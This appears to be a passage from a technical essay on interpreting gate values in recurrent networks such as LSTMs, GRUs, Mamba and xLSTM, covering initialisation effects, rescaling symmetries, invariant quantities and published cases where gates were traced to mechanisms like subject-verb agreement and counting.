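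g_c = (1 − σ(b_f)) / (σ(b_i)·σ(b_o))

With all biases at 0, g_c is 2. Practitioners often raise the forget bias to 1 or 2 so that the network starts with a longer memory. Raising it to 2 without changing the others lowers g_c to 0.48, which means that much weaker recurrent weights can make the network chaotic. Chrono initialisation avoids this by setting b_i = −b_f. The numerator then equals σ(b_i) and cancels, so g_c stays at 2 for any memory length. Two untrained LSTMs with g = 1 and the same forget biases can therefore treat old information very differently, depending on their input gate biases.

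Fioratti and colleagues also used gated networks as reservoirs, training only the final readout and leaving all recurrent weights random. The networks forecast a chaotic time series best when g was near the critical value. So gates can contribute to useful memory without being trained, and their usefulness doesn't show that the model learned them.

In *Not All Structure Is Learned*, Alence (2026) addresses the problem of separating the representations a recurrent network learns from those it has before training. Comparisons with untrained networks have given quite different results. In *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations* (2026), a statistic of the network's internal representations rose during training from about 0.27 to about 0.94 in GRUs and LSTMs, but fell from 0.66 to 0.55 in networks without gates. A reader who saw only the trained ungated networks might have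 credited training with structure that it had reduced. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) reports that the states of an untrained recurrent network had more regularities and less variety than those of a trained one.

By contrast, a control in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) used a random recurrent network constrained to output the same correct actions as the trained agents. The random network's internal states had none of the trained networks' geometric structure, which is good evidence that this structure came from training and was not just a by-product of the correct outputs.

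### Tokens that look special by chance or by frequency

An untrained gate can seem to single out a kind of token. If the gate in a model's first layer sees only the current token, each untrained head assigns every token a random but fixed value. Among 50 common tokens, the full stop has a one in 50 chance of getting the lowest value in any given head, so a layer with 48 heads should have about one head whose gate is lowest at full stops. The dip would probably be small, because networks usually start with small weights, but a colour scale stretched to fit the data would make it look large.

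Token frequency can add to this during training. A full stop occurs thousands of times as often as a rare surname, so its vector receives far more updates. Its gate value can move far from its initial value while the surname's stays close to where it began. A plot would then seem to show special treatment of sentence boundaries, when the model had only adjusted its gates more for common tokens. Comparing the full stop with "the" and "of", instead of with the average token, would remove most of this difference.

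### Gates that training did change

Some gates end up so far from their starting values that training must have moved them. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) added simple memory units to a 125-million-parameter Transformer. Each unit scores from 0 to 1 how strongly a feature is present at each token and keeps either a running maximum or a running average of that score. Each unit also has a learned forgetting rate, which Oskin started at the limit where the unit forgets nothing.

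After training, every unit forgot within a few tokens. The median half-life was about 1.5 tokens, equivalent to a constant retention factor of 0.63. Initialization can't explain this short memory, because the units started at the opposite extreme.

Oskin argues that the units adjusted to the distance between certain words. Some fired at a comparative such as "taller" and helped to predict "than", and others linked passive participles to "by". This explanation is sensible for the units he could interpret, but they make up only a few percent of the network. The other units also forgot quickly, possibly for different reasons. The model's attention can retrieve older information, so these units may not have needed long memories. Regularisation could also reduce retention. If a retention factor is the sigmoid of a parameter, and training steadily shrinks all parameters towards 0, the factor drifts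 towards 0.5, which is a half-life of one token.

Fan and colleagues give a more controlled demonstration and explain why gates sometimes fail to learn. In a network whose gates read only the input, the error signal reaching a gate at an early token is proportional to the product of the retention factors at all later tokens. A channel that forgets too quickly therefore receives almost no signal to forget more slowly. Over 99 tokens, a constant retention factor of 0.5 shrinks the signal to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size, while a factor of 0.99 leaves 37% of it.

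Fan and colleagues used sequences with two informative tokens among filler. The two tokens are either both from the set {0, 1} or both from {2, 3}, and the model has to report which set it is and whether the tokens are equal. In hard sequences, the two tokens are at opposite ends. GRUs and LSTMs trained only on hard sequences dropped to about 50% accuracy as the sequences got longer, which is the score of a model that recognises the set from one token and guesses whether the two are equal. When 20% of the training sequences instead had both informative tokens in the last ten positions, average accuracy on hard sequences stayed at roughly 90% or higher at all lengths tested.

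Some of what the networks learned carried over to sequences without this help. When only the set {2, 3} had easy training sequences, accuracy on hard sequences with {0, 1} still rose to between 70% and 85% at longer lengths. Fan and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to preserve their state through filler, which is the same for both sets. The choice of ten positions also mattered, because much smaller windows hold too little filler for the gates to learn what to ignore, and much larger ones make the easy sequences hard again.

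The gate values fit this explanation, at least in the individual runs that Fan and colleagues plotted for a simpler version with one set of informative tokens. In a GRU that had seen easy sequences, the average retention factor became higher at filler tokens and lower at informative tokens. In a GRU trained only on hard sequences, the values did not clearly separate. Both GRUs had the same architecture and the same kind of random start, so the difference must come from the training data.

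In the LSTM, the average forget gate at filler tokens also rose, but Fan and colleagues do not conclude that the cell preserved its contents, because the input gate may still be writing to it. If a cell holds the value 1, has a forget gate of exactly 1, and receives another 0.5 at each of ten filler tokens, it ends at 6 even though the forget gate erased nothing. The output gate also affects what leaves the cell. They therefore also measured how much the hidden state changed at each token, and the changes at filler tokens became small relative to those at informative tokens. This is better evidence of selective updating than the gate average, although they acknowledge that they haven't isolated its causal role.

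Mamba and xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM, averaged above 80% even when they trained only on hard sequences. Fan and colleagues don't know why, but starting values are one possible explanation. The biases of their LSTM's forget gates started close to 0, which puts the retention factor near 0.5, while Mamba's starting range for Δ gives factors of 0.90 to 0.999 where A = −1. Training an LSTM with chrono initialisation on the hard sequences would be a simple test of this explanation.

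### When the starting value decides what the model learns

A gate that barely changes during training can still determine what the rest of the network learns. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simplified Mamba-2 head with a single decay rate for all tokens. The task has P items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence lists some of the items with their labels, and each label is flipped with a small probability ε. The model is then given one of these items again and must output the label it had in that sequence. It can memorise the fixed labels in its weights, which gives the right answer with probability 1 − ε, or look up the label in the sequence, a form of in-context learning that always gives the right answer.

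Let α be the cumulative retention between the item and the question. At the start of training, lookup develops faster than memorisation if α is above roughly

√((1 − 2ε)/P)

With 100 items and a flip probability of 0.1, this threshold is about 0.09. A retention factor of 0.99 keeps α above it for about 240 tokens, and a factor of 0.9 for only about 23. Below the threshold, the model memorises first and eventually switches to lookup, after a time proportional to 1/(α·log(1/α)). At a factor of 0.9, moving the item from 50 to 100 tokens before the question makes the model take about a hundred times longer to switch.

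Some forgetting helps in long sequences, because without decay every irrelevant item adds noise to the state. For items with 64 dimensions, the formula that Tong and colleagues derive gives an error rate of about 16% with 64 irrelevant items and 46% with 6,400, where 50% is guessing. Decay limits this noise but also restricts how far back the model can retrieve information.

In the long-sequence experiments, the gate stayed close to its starting value throughout training, so a plot of the trained gate would mostly show the value the researchers set. The model did not learn this value, but it still determines how far back the model can retrieve a label.

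Tong and colleagues found a related effect in pretrained Mamba models. They changed the gating parameter by hand before fine-tuning the models to call software tools described in the prompt. Depending on the change, the models hallucinated more or less often, and weaker gating than pretraining had produced could improve performance. So even a gate value learned in training isn't necessarily the best one for a given task.

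Structure that designers impose can also help with ordinary text. The statistical dependence between words falls roughly as a power of the distance between them, which at long distances is slower than exponential decay. A single LSTM channel with a constant forget gate forgets exponentially, but many channels with a suitable mix of half-lives can together approximate a power law. In 2021 Shivangi Mahto and colleagues therefore imposed such a mix through the forget-gate biases, and the language model's perplexity improved, especially on rare words. Channels with different timescales also carried information about different types of words.

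The timescales in that model are useful although they weren't learned. Mahto and colleagues also found that LSTMs trained in the usual way came close to the same mix of timescales. This result matters more for the premise that training produces gate patterns, because it suggests that training on text favours these timescales even when nobody imposes them.

### Controls

Some of these checks need only the original model, while others require new training runs.

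- Record the gates before the first training step, on the same text, and compare each channel with its own starting value. Layer averages can stay the same while individual channels move in opposite directions. If nobody saved the initial weights, it may be possible to recreate them by rerunning the initialisation with the same random seed, as in *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations*.
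- Train from different starting values, for example with all retention factors near 0.5 in one model and near 0.99 in another. If both arrive at the same pattern, the start isn't responsible for it. Oskin's units would be a good subject, since they all started from the same extreme.
- Use several seeds for the untrained networks as well as the trained ones. In *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which measures structure in the representations of small networks, the results for untrained networks varied strongly from seed to seed. For one architecture, the untrained network had the larger structure in five of 12 comparisons. A single untrained network could have supported either conclusion.
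- Train on shuffled text. Shuffling all tokens preserves their frequencies but destroys the dependencies between them, so a pattern that still appears can't depend on grammar or topic. For a head that seems to reset at full stops, shuffling whole sentences is more informative. The previous sentence then says nothing about the next one, and if the head's job is to keep sentences apart, the reset should become stronger.
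- Freeze the gates at their random starting values and train everything else. If the model does equally well, it didn't need to learn its gates for the task, even if they change when training is free to move them.
- Compare tokens of similar frequency, and count how many heads single out an arbitrary common token as strongly as the supposed full-stop head singles out the full stop.

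## Different gate values that compute the same function

Even if training produced a gate pattern, the pattern may partly reflect a choice of units, just as a temperature reading of 20 depends on using Celsius. The argument's third premise, that the pattern belongs to the function the network computes, would then fail. We can test this premise with algebra by checking whether different gate values can compute the same function.

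### Rescaling the state

The derivation is short. Write a head's update as S_t = a_t·S_(t-1) + u_t, where a_t is the retention factor and u_t is whatever the head writes. Pick any positive numbers s_1, s_2, and so on, and build a second head whose state is always S′_t = s_t·S_t. Multiplying the first update by s_t gives

S′_t = (a_t·s_t / s_(t-1))·S′_(t-1) + s_t·u_t

The second head therefore has the retention factor a′_t = a_t·s_t / s_(t-1) and the write u′_t = s_t·u_t. Its raw output is s_t times the first head's. If the next step divides the output vector by its size, s_t cancels and the rest of the network receives the same numbers from both heads.

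If a is constant at 0.9 and s_t = 0.9^(−t), then a′ is 1 at every token. The second head never forgets, but its writes grow relative to those of the first head and are about 37,600 times as large by token 100. If the first head writes with strength 1 at each of three tokens, the writes end up with weights of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the first head, and 1.11, 1.23 and 1.37 in the second. In both heads, the first token has 29.9% of the total weight. But the half-life calculated from the gate is 6.6 tokens for the first head and infinite for the second.

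The same trick can turn any sequence of positive factors into any other. For example, a head with a constant factor of 0.98 has an equivalent whose factor drops to 0.2 at every full stop, like the hypothetical head of the earlier sections. In the equivalent head, each full stop also shrinks every later write to about a fifth. The old sentence and the new one therefore have the same relative strength as in the original head, even though the printout would show a reset at every sentence end.

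### The stabiliser in xLSTM

A published design uses this freedom on purpose. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, gave the LSTM an exponential input gate, which can produce numbers too large for the computer to represent. They therefore carry along an extra number, the stabiliser state m_t, and replace both gates:

m_t = max(log f_t + m_(t-1), log i_t)

f′_t = exp(log f_t + m_(t-1) − m_t)

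i′_t = exp(log i_t − m_t)

This is the rescaling above with s_t = exp(−m_t). The sLSTM, the variant whose cells hold single numbers, divides its cell state by a normaliser n_t = f_t·n_(t-1) + i_t. The new gates multiply both the cell state and the normaliser by exp(−m_t), so the factor cancels. Pöppel and colleagues show in an appendix that the replacement changes neither the network's output nor the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. The factor would also cancel for any other sequence m_t.

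Anyone who records "the forget gate" of an xLSTM may get f or f′, depending on which variable in the code they save. To see how much this matters, suppose f is 0.9 at every token and i is 1 at every token except one, where it is e^5, or about 148.

| Token | f | f′ | Share of weight from earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token, long after the start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The strong token | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.057 |
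| The token after it | 0.9 | 1 | 0.993 |

In the plot of f nothing happens. In the plot of f′ the cell wipes itself almost clean and then retains perfectly for 47 tokens. What actually happens is that one token writes so strongly that everything older makes up only about 6% of the total weight. The last column shows this. It is f_t·n_(t-1) / n_t, and it comes out the same from either pair of gates because the factors s_t cancel. (With s_t = 1/n_t, this share becomes the retention factor itself, and the two weights sum to 1 as in a GRU.)

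Other designs also allow different internal values to produce the same output. *Retentive Network* (2023) normalises each head's output, so multiplying a head by a number before this step does not change the result. It uses this property, again to improve numerical precision. According to Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025), in *Tiled Flash Linear Attention*, almost all other gated linear recurrent models also put a normalisation layer after the recurrence.

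A different kind of duplicate appears in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), which adds a second gate r to adjust the forget gate f. The effective retention factor is

g = 2·r·f + (1 − 2r)·f²

A g of 0.9 can come from f = 0.9 with r = 0.5, or from f = 0.7 with r of about 0.98. For this g, f can range from about 0.68 to 0.95, so a half-life read from a plot of f alone could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 tokens, when the real one is 6.6.

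### Trading Δ against A in Mamba

*Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (2020) gives a small example of a model with one parameter too many, x′ = (a + b)·x. Observing x determines the sum a + b but neither a nor b. Similarly, Mamba's retention factor, exp(Δ_t·A), determines the product of Δ_t and A but not their separate values.

A coordinate with Δ = 0.01 and A = −2 has the same half-life, about 35 tokens, as one with Δ = 0.02 and A = −1. The second looks twice as active on a heatmap of Δ. It also writes twice as strongly under Gu and Dao's write formula, but the linear layer after the recurrence can cancel this by halving the channel's output.

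Values of Δ therefore can't be meaningfully compared across channels without A. Within a single coordinate they can be, because A is the same for every token, so doubling Δ doubles the decay on a log scale. A plot comparing channels should show Δ·|A|, or the half-life it implies, separately for each coordinate. The choice of measure matters in practice, because different measures give different answers about which Mamba units respond to boundary tokens, as a later section describes.

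Trading Δ for A is only approximate, because Δ is the softplus of a linear function of the input, and changing that function doesn't simply double Δ. The obvious way to try this is to add ln 2 to the bias. That turns a Δ of 0.01 into 0.0199, which is nearly double, but it turns a Δ of 3 into 3.67 instead of 6. With A halved, a token with that larger Δ that used to leave 5% of the old state would now leave 16%. So a channel that only ever decays slowly can make the trade and compute almost the same function, but a channel that also makes sharp resets can't.

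### Mixing the channels of a head

When a head has a single retention factor, what its channels represent can also change without changing the factor or the output. The head stores S_t = α_t·S_(t-1) + v_t·k_tᵀ and outputs S_t·q_t. Multiplying every key by an invertible matrix M and every query by the inverse of Mᵀ changes the state to S_t·Mᵀ, but the two matrices cancel in the output. The factor α_t can stay the same because it is a single number, which commutes with any matrix.

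In Beck and colleagues' mLSTM, the xLSTM variant with a matrix state, keys and queries are linear functions of the layer's input. The change of basis M can therefore be absorbed into the weights and biases, giving another mLSTM of the same size with the same output. Suppose one key channel responds to names and another to numbers. After a 45-degree rotation, both channels respond equally strongly to names and numbers. A claim such as "channel 5 stores names" can therefore be true of one model and false of another that computes the same function.

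A separate gate for each key channel removes most of this freedom. The retention factors then form a diagonal matrix diag(d_t), and the change of coordinates turns it into M^(−T)·diag(d_t)·Mᵀ, where M^(−T) is the inverse of Mᵀ. This stays diagonal at every token only if M never mixes channels with different factors. Channels can still swap places or change scale, and channels that always share the same factor can still mix. Mishra and colleagues tried such a gate in M²RNN but went back to one number per head because the finer gate gave only marginal improvement and needed many more parameters, though it might have been the better choice for interpreting single channels.

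Nonlinearities on the keys and queries also limit this freedom. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet apply the SiLU function to each coordinate of the keys and queries. Mixing coordinates before SiLU doesn't give the same result as mixing them after it, so the weights can't in general absorb M unless it only reorders coordinates. In Gated DeltaNet, the keys also have length 1 and appear in the overwrite term k_t·k_tᵀ. A rotation preserves the keys' length and the form of this term, but a stretch doesn't. One can still describe the state of such a head in rotated coordinates, but the original coordinates are special because SiLU acts on them.

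### Why a trained network can't use most rescalings

Real gates are much more constrained than the rescaling derivation, which lets s_t take any value. A gate can't exceed 1, and many designs also cap the write strength. The head that never forgets would need writes that grow with every token, and after about 840 tokens its multiplier would exceed the largest number in the usual 32-bit format. The head's weights would also have to compute the token's position in the text.

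Some designs tie the two gates together. In M²RNN, the old state has weight f_t and the new candidate has weight 1 − f_t. If we multiply the state at each step t by s_t and leave the candidates unchanged, the weights become f_t·s_t / s_(t-1) and (1 − f_t)·s_t. These must still sum to 1, so if s_(t-1) is 1, s_t must also be 1, and the gate values don't change.

Even without a tie, a derivation also shows that gates that depend only on the current token are strongly limited. Suppose that the write also depends only on the current token, that every token writes something, and that any token can follow any other. The second head must obey the same rules. Its write is s_t·u_t, so s_t can depend only on the current token. Its retention factor, a_t·s_t / s_(t-1), would vary with the previous token unless s were the same for all tokens. So s is constant, and a′_t equals a_t.

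Control theory has a more general version of this result. A realisation is a set of equations that reproduces a system's behaviour, and it is minimal if it has as few state variables as possible. *Quantum Hamiltonian Identifiability via a Similarity Transformation Approach and Beyond* (2018) restates Kalman's equivalence theorem, by which any two minimal realisations of the same linear system with constant matrices differ only by an invertible change of coordinates.

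Petreczky, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of input-output maps and their minimal realizations*, use the corresponding theorem for systems whose matrix A_u depends on the current input u and whose readout is linear. One fixed change of coordinates T then connects any two minimal realisations, for all inputs at once:

A′_u = T·A_u·T^(−1)

If A_u is a single number times the identity, as in a head with a scalar gate, T cancels and the retention factors are the same in both. Petreczky and colleagues also prove that if such a system's output decays uniformly, it decays exponentially, and that every minimal realisation has the same decay rate.

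*Minimal realizations of input-output behaviors by LPV state-space representations with affine dependency* (2023) likewise finds one constant change of coordinates for systems whose matrices vary with an outside signal. *Affine LPV systems* (2012) contrasts this with a more general theory in which the change of coordinates may depend on the signal. The factor s_t is of this second kind.

These theorems don't cover most language models completely. They assume a linear readout and a minimal model, but a normalisation layer ignores scale, and a trained head may have unused dimensions. They also assume that everything depends on the current token, which is only partly true. In Mamba, a short convolution makes the gate and the write depend on the last few tokens, so s_t can depend on all but the oldest of them. That could move a dip from one token to its neighbour. But the cumulative retention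 between tokens j and t changes only by the factor s_t / s_j, because the intermediate scale factors cancel. If s stays between 0.2 and 1, this is at most a factor of five, however far apart the tokens are. The long-run rate of decay is therefore much safer to interpret than the gate value at one token. In higher layers, the input can carry information from much further back, which allows more rescalings in principle.

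Normalisation layers don't remove differences in scale completely either. To avoid dividing by zero, the usual version adds a small constant, typically 0.000001, to the mean square of the output before taking the root. In the rewritten head whose factor drops to 0.2 at every full stop, an output of size 1 would shrink to about 0.00035 after five full stops. The constant would then be much larger than the mean square, and the normalised output would be only about a third of what it should be.

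Beck and colleagues suspect that trained gates make use of this by keeping the state so small that the normalised output goes towards zero. In their tests, the best setting combined the usual constant with input-gate biases that start at −10, which for a sigmoid gate means a write strength of about 0.00005. Results depended on both settings, which suggests that the absolute size of the state matters in these models. Beck and colleagues also replaced the exponential input gate with a sigmoid and dropped the normaliser, and perplexity barely changed (13.22 and 13.21 for models of 1.4 billion parameters with eight heads). This shows that input gates on quite different scales can work equally well, but it isn't an example of the rescaling, because models with equal scores can compute different functions.

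The rescaling weakens the third premise less than it first appears to. It is reasonable to take a scalar retention factor at face value if the gate depends on the current token and the readout is linear, but not if the readout is normalised and the write gate is unbounded, as in xLSTM.

### Quantities that survive

The weight of token j in the output at token t is the product of a readout, a cumulative retention and a write. Rescaling multiplies the write by s_j and the cumulative retention by s_t / s_j, so it multiplies the whole weight by s_t. This factor is the same for every earlier token, so the influence of one token relative to another in the same output doesn't change. It also doesn't change when a change in Δ is offset by a change in A, or when M mixes the key channels, because the match between query and key stays the same.

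| Quantity | Rescaling by s_t | Trading Δ for A | Mixing key channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one state channel | changes | changes | changes |
| Δ | changes | changes | same |
| Retention factor, one per head | changes | same | same |
| Cumulative retention | changes | same | same |
| Relative influence of two tokens | same | same | same |

*Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this rule for differential equation models. Observations can determine a parameter combination, at least locally, exactly when it stays the same under every change of parameters and states that preserves the output.

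One test for the full-stop head is to compare how much the last word of the old sentence and the first word of the new one contribute to the head's output a few tokens later. The head favours the new sentence if, on average over many texts, the ratio of the old word's contribution to the new word's is much smaller than the ratio of the earlier word's to the later word's for two words equally far apart within one sentence. The contributions have to include how strongly the head wrote each word. The rewritten head fails this test despite its dips, because its later writes shrink along with the old content, which leaves the ratio the same as in the head with a constant factor of 0.98.

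Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* that infinitely many recurrences can produce the same grid of token-to-token weights when those weights don't depend on the input. The smallest state needed to produce the grid is given by the rank, or number of independent directions, of the block that links all inputs before a given token to all outputs from that token on. When the weights depend on the input, as in gated models, the rank gives only a lower bound on the state size. They found that this measure correlates with accuracy on recall tasks, and that delimiters such as end-of-speech tokens affect it differently in different architectures.

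The rescaling doesn't change rank, because it only multiplies rows by positive numbers. For the same reason, rank doesn't reveal a partial reset. A head that keeps a fifth of its state at a full stop has the same rank as one that keeps everything, and only a factor of exactly 0 would lower it. In practice, Parnichkun and colleagues either count the singular values (the strengths of the independent directions) above a threshold or compute a smooth average from their relative sizes. The count can fall after a partial reset, but it can also fall when the state is expressed in larger units, which makes all the numbers smaller. Dividing each row by its total size first would stop the count from depending on units.

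## Cases in which gates were traced to a mechanism

Researchers have traced gate values to something the network does in a few small recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs and GRUs from 2018 and 2019. The most complete case concerns matching a verb to its subject, the task that the hypothetical full-stop head was supposed to help with.

### Singular and plural in an LSTM

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", a language model has to retain the information that "boys" is plural after reading the singular "car" to get the verb right. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM does this. The model had two layers of 650 units and was trained to predict words in Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement. The researchers generated 600 sentences for each condition and counted how often the model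 gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

They then set each unit's activation to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test. Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when zeroed, and this was on the hard sentences, where a noun of the opposite number stands between subject and verb. Zeroing unit 776 hurt accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and zeroing unit 988 only on those with singular subjects.

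| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop below 10% |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | drop below 10% | 54.2% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | drop below 10% |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | drop below 10% | drop below 10% |
| natural sentences, mixed | 93.9% | 75.3% | drop below 10% |

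Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how an LSTM cell would have to set its gates to carry the subject's number to the verb. At the subject, the forget gate should be near 0 to clear old content, while the input gate opens to write the new number. Between subject and verb, the forget gate should be near 1 and the input gate near 0, so that the cell keeps the number and doesn't add "car" to it. Just before the verb, the output gate should open.

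The recorded gates of both units followed this plan, except that one input gate was still partly open one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "school buses", where the second noun carries the number. The weights from each unit to the output layer also fit the plan, since they separate singular from plural verb forms and have the signs needed to favour the right one.

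To find what sets these gates, Lakretz and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts, from the activity of all units, how many grammatical phrases are still open at each word. Unit 1150, which has one of the largest weights in the regression, rises in activity from the subject to the main verb and drops right after it, even when a clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average connection, and its connections to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0.

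The evidence for the two number units is strong, because all the other single-unit ablations serve as controls and general damage would not have separated singular from plural so cleanly. The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker. Lakretz and colleagues ablated it only together with the other syntax units. This lowered accuracy on most of the hard sentences more than ablating random sets of the same size did. They also never changed a gate by itself. Zeroing a unit's activation removes everything the unit holds, so it tests the whole unit rather than the gate. A direct test would be to open the input gate of unit 776 at "car" and check whether the model switches to "greets".

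No single-unit ablation impaired the model on easy sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues found ten further units that carry the number of the most recent noun, and removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences. The two long-range units almost always held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb, possibly because these short-range units interfered. That interaction remained unexplained, as did how unit 1150 recognises the main subject. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) built on the circuit to study sentences in which one dependency lies inside another.

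### Counting

An LSTM can also use its separate forget and input gates to count. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the task of recognising strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The obvious solution is to add 1 for every a, subtract 1 for every b, and check for 0 at the end. With both gates at 1, an LSTM cell adds each candidate g_t to its old value, so it can count if g_t is close to +1 at each a and close to −1 at each b. A gate value of 1 is at the end of the gate's range, which makes it easy to learn and keep stable.

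A GRU can't count without limit. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, both between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range. With finite precision, the range contains a limited number of values, and the count eventually runs out of them. A GRU could count a's by halving its state each time (z = 0.5 and ĥ = 0), but to count back down it would have to double the state, and 1 − z, which multiplies the old state, can't exceed 1. It would also have to hold its gate at exactly 0.5. The GRU has this limit because the same gate controls both forgetting and writing, and Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM with the two tied together also loses the ability.

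LSTMs and GRUs with ten channels were trained to recognise strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, up to 100 of each. The LSTM recognised correct strings up to about 256 of each letter. The GRU made mistakes within the training range: starting at 39 a's, it accepted strings with one b too many. A second task added an equal number of c's, with up to 50 of each letter in training, and the LSTM was reliable up to 100 of each. On random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% on the first task and 98.6% on the second, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%.

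In plots of the LSTM's cell values, one channel counts by rising through the a's and falling through the b's. In the three-letter task, two channels count this way. Weiss and colleagues didn't ablate these channels, but the LSTM's errors support the counting account. Beyond 256 a's, it rejected correct strings and accepted those with one extra b, as a slightly inaccurate counter would. The gates weren't quite at the ends of their range, and the small deviations added up. For example, if a cell added 0.99 for each a and subtracted 0.98 for each b, it would end at 1 after 100 a's and 100 b's, but at 0.02 with one extra b.

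This sensitivity is another reason to distrust a plot that shows a forget gate "near 1". If f is 0.99 instead of 1 and the cell adds 1 at each step, the count can never exceed 100, because at that point the cell loses as much as it gains.

Later, *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) tested recurrent networks on more counting languages and on nested brackets of two kinds. According to the summary of the theory in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a finite-state machine cannot express the LSTM's update, while GRUs are in some ways no more powerful than simple recurrent networks without gates.

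### Sentiment as a position on a line

Some mechanisms are easier to describe for the whole state than for single gates. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs, a third gated design and ungated networks to label reviews as positive or negative. They treated each network as a dynamical system with the update h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t) and looked for the points where its state stops changing.

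A fixed point is a state h that the update F leaves unchanged when there is no input. The search for such states started from states that the network had visited while reading reviews, and minimised the average squared difference between h and F(h, 0). For each architecture, it found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay close to a single curve in the high-dimensional state space. One end of the curve corresponded to a positive verdict and the other to a negative one.

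To find out how long the network remembers a word, they approximated the update near each fixed point by a linear one:

Δh_t = J_rec·Δh_(t-1) + J_inp·x_t

Here Δh is the distance from the fixed point, and the two matrices J contain the derivatives of F with respect to the old state and the input. Along an eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue λ, a disturbance is multiplied by λ^k after k words. λ is therefore a retention factor for a direction in the state, not for a single channel. Its time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, is the number of words after which about 37% of the disturbance is left.

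For an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words and the next two about 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, a time constant of 1,000 preserves 84% of a word's effect, while one of 100 preserves only 17%. The slowest direction ran along the curve of fixed points. Words like "great" pushed the state one way along this curve, words like "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The network thus keeps a running total of the evidence, using a mechanism known as a line attractor.

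The forget gates alone would not reveal this memory, because a channel can rewrite what it loses. For example, a GRU channel with a retention factor of 0.5 keeps its value exactly if its candidate content equals that value. Unlike a gate plot, the matrix J_rec includes this rewriting. Most of the ungated networks also formed a line attractor, so the mechanism doesn't depend on gates.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived four predictions from the line-attractor account before checking them, so the account does more than describe a plot. However, they didn't remove the slow direction to see whether classification would fail. The linear approximation was off by about 10% after one step, and the errors accumulated, so a fully linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original.

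The account also does not cover word order, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues left open how the networks handle phrases like "not bad". Word order may have little effect on the scores. On Yelp, the LSTM scored 95.05% and a model that only weighs individual words scored 93.37%. On IMDB film reviews, the simpler model scored higher, at 88.53% against the LSTM's 86.93%. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied how a GRU handles modifiers in an artificial task, where "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the following four. The GRU again had a line attractor, and it handled the two modifiers through additional directions that decay quickly.

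According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the stable states for more than two categories form a shape with one fewer dimension than there are categories, such as a triangle for three.

### Extracting an automaton

If a network's states form separate clumps instead of a line, one can try to replace it with a finite automaton, a machine that has a limited number of states and a table of which state follows which at each symbol. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, did this in four steps:

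1. Run the trained network on a set of texts and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group similar hidden states into k clusters, and treat each cluster as one state of the automaton.
3. For each cluster and symbol, count which cluster comes next, and keep only the most frequent transition.
4. Apply the network's own classifier to the centre of each cluster to decide whether ending there means "yes" or "no".

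One study compared networks with no gates, one gate (the minimal gated unit, or MGU), two gates (the GRU) and three gates (the LSTM). One task was to recognise the string 0110 among all four-bit strings. The automaton extracted from the MGU needed six clusters on average to do this perfectly, compared with 11 for the ungated network, 11.2 for the GRU and 14.6 for the LSTM. In another task, the networks had to detect three zeros in a row. A hand-written automaton needs only four states for this, but the extracted ones needed 13.6 clusters for the MGU and 31.8 for the LSTM just to reach 70% accuracy. Three of the five GRUs did not reach 70% even with 200 clusters.

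Hou and Zhou conclude that a recurrent network should have gates, but as few as possible. This finding is tentative because it rests on five small networks of each kind, and it concerns how compactly the states cluster, not what any gate does.

On the three-zeros task, the automaton extracted from the MGU agreed with the network more often than with the correct answers, so it also reproduced some of the network's mistakes. It was usually less accurate than the network, because dropping rare transitions loses information. In Méloux and colleagues' terms, an automaton describes the "what" of a mechanism but not the "where". It doesn't show whether a transition between clusters comes from an open input gate, a closed forget gate or both.

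The method also describes networks in terms of discrete states, though their dynamics may not be discrete. For IMDB reviews, Hou and Zhou got the best results with two clusters, and the words that led to the "yes" state were mostly positive. A two-state machine can't keep a running total, so it is at best a crude summary of a network that accumulates evidence along a line.

### A network that imitates a hidden Markov model

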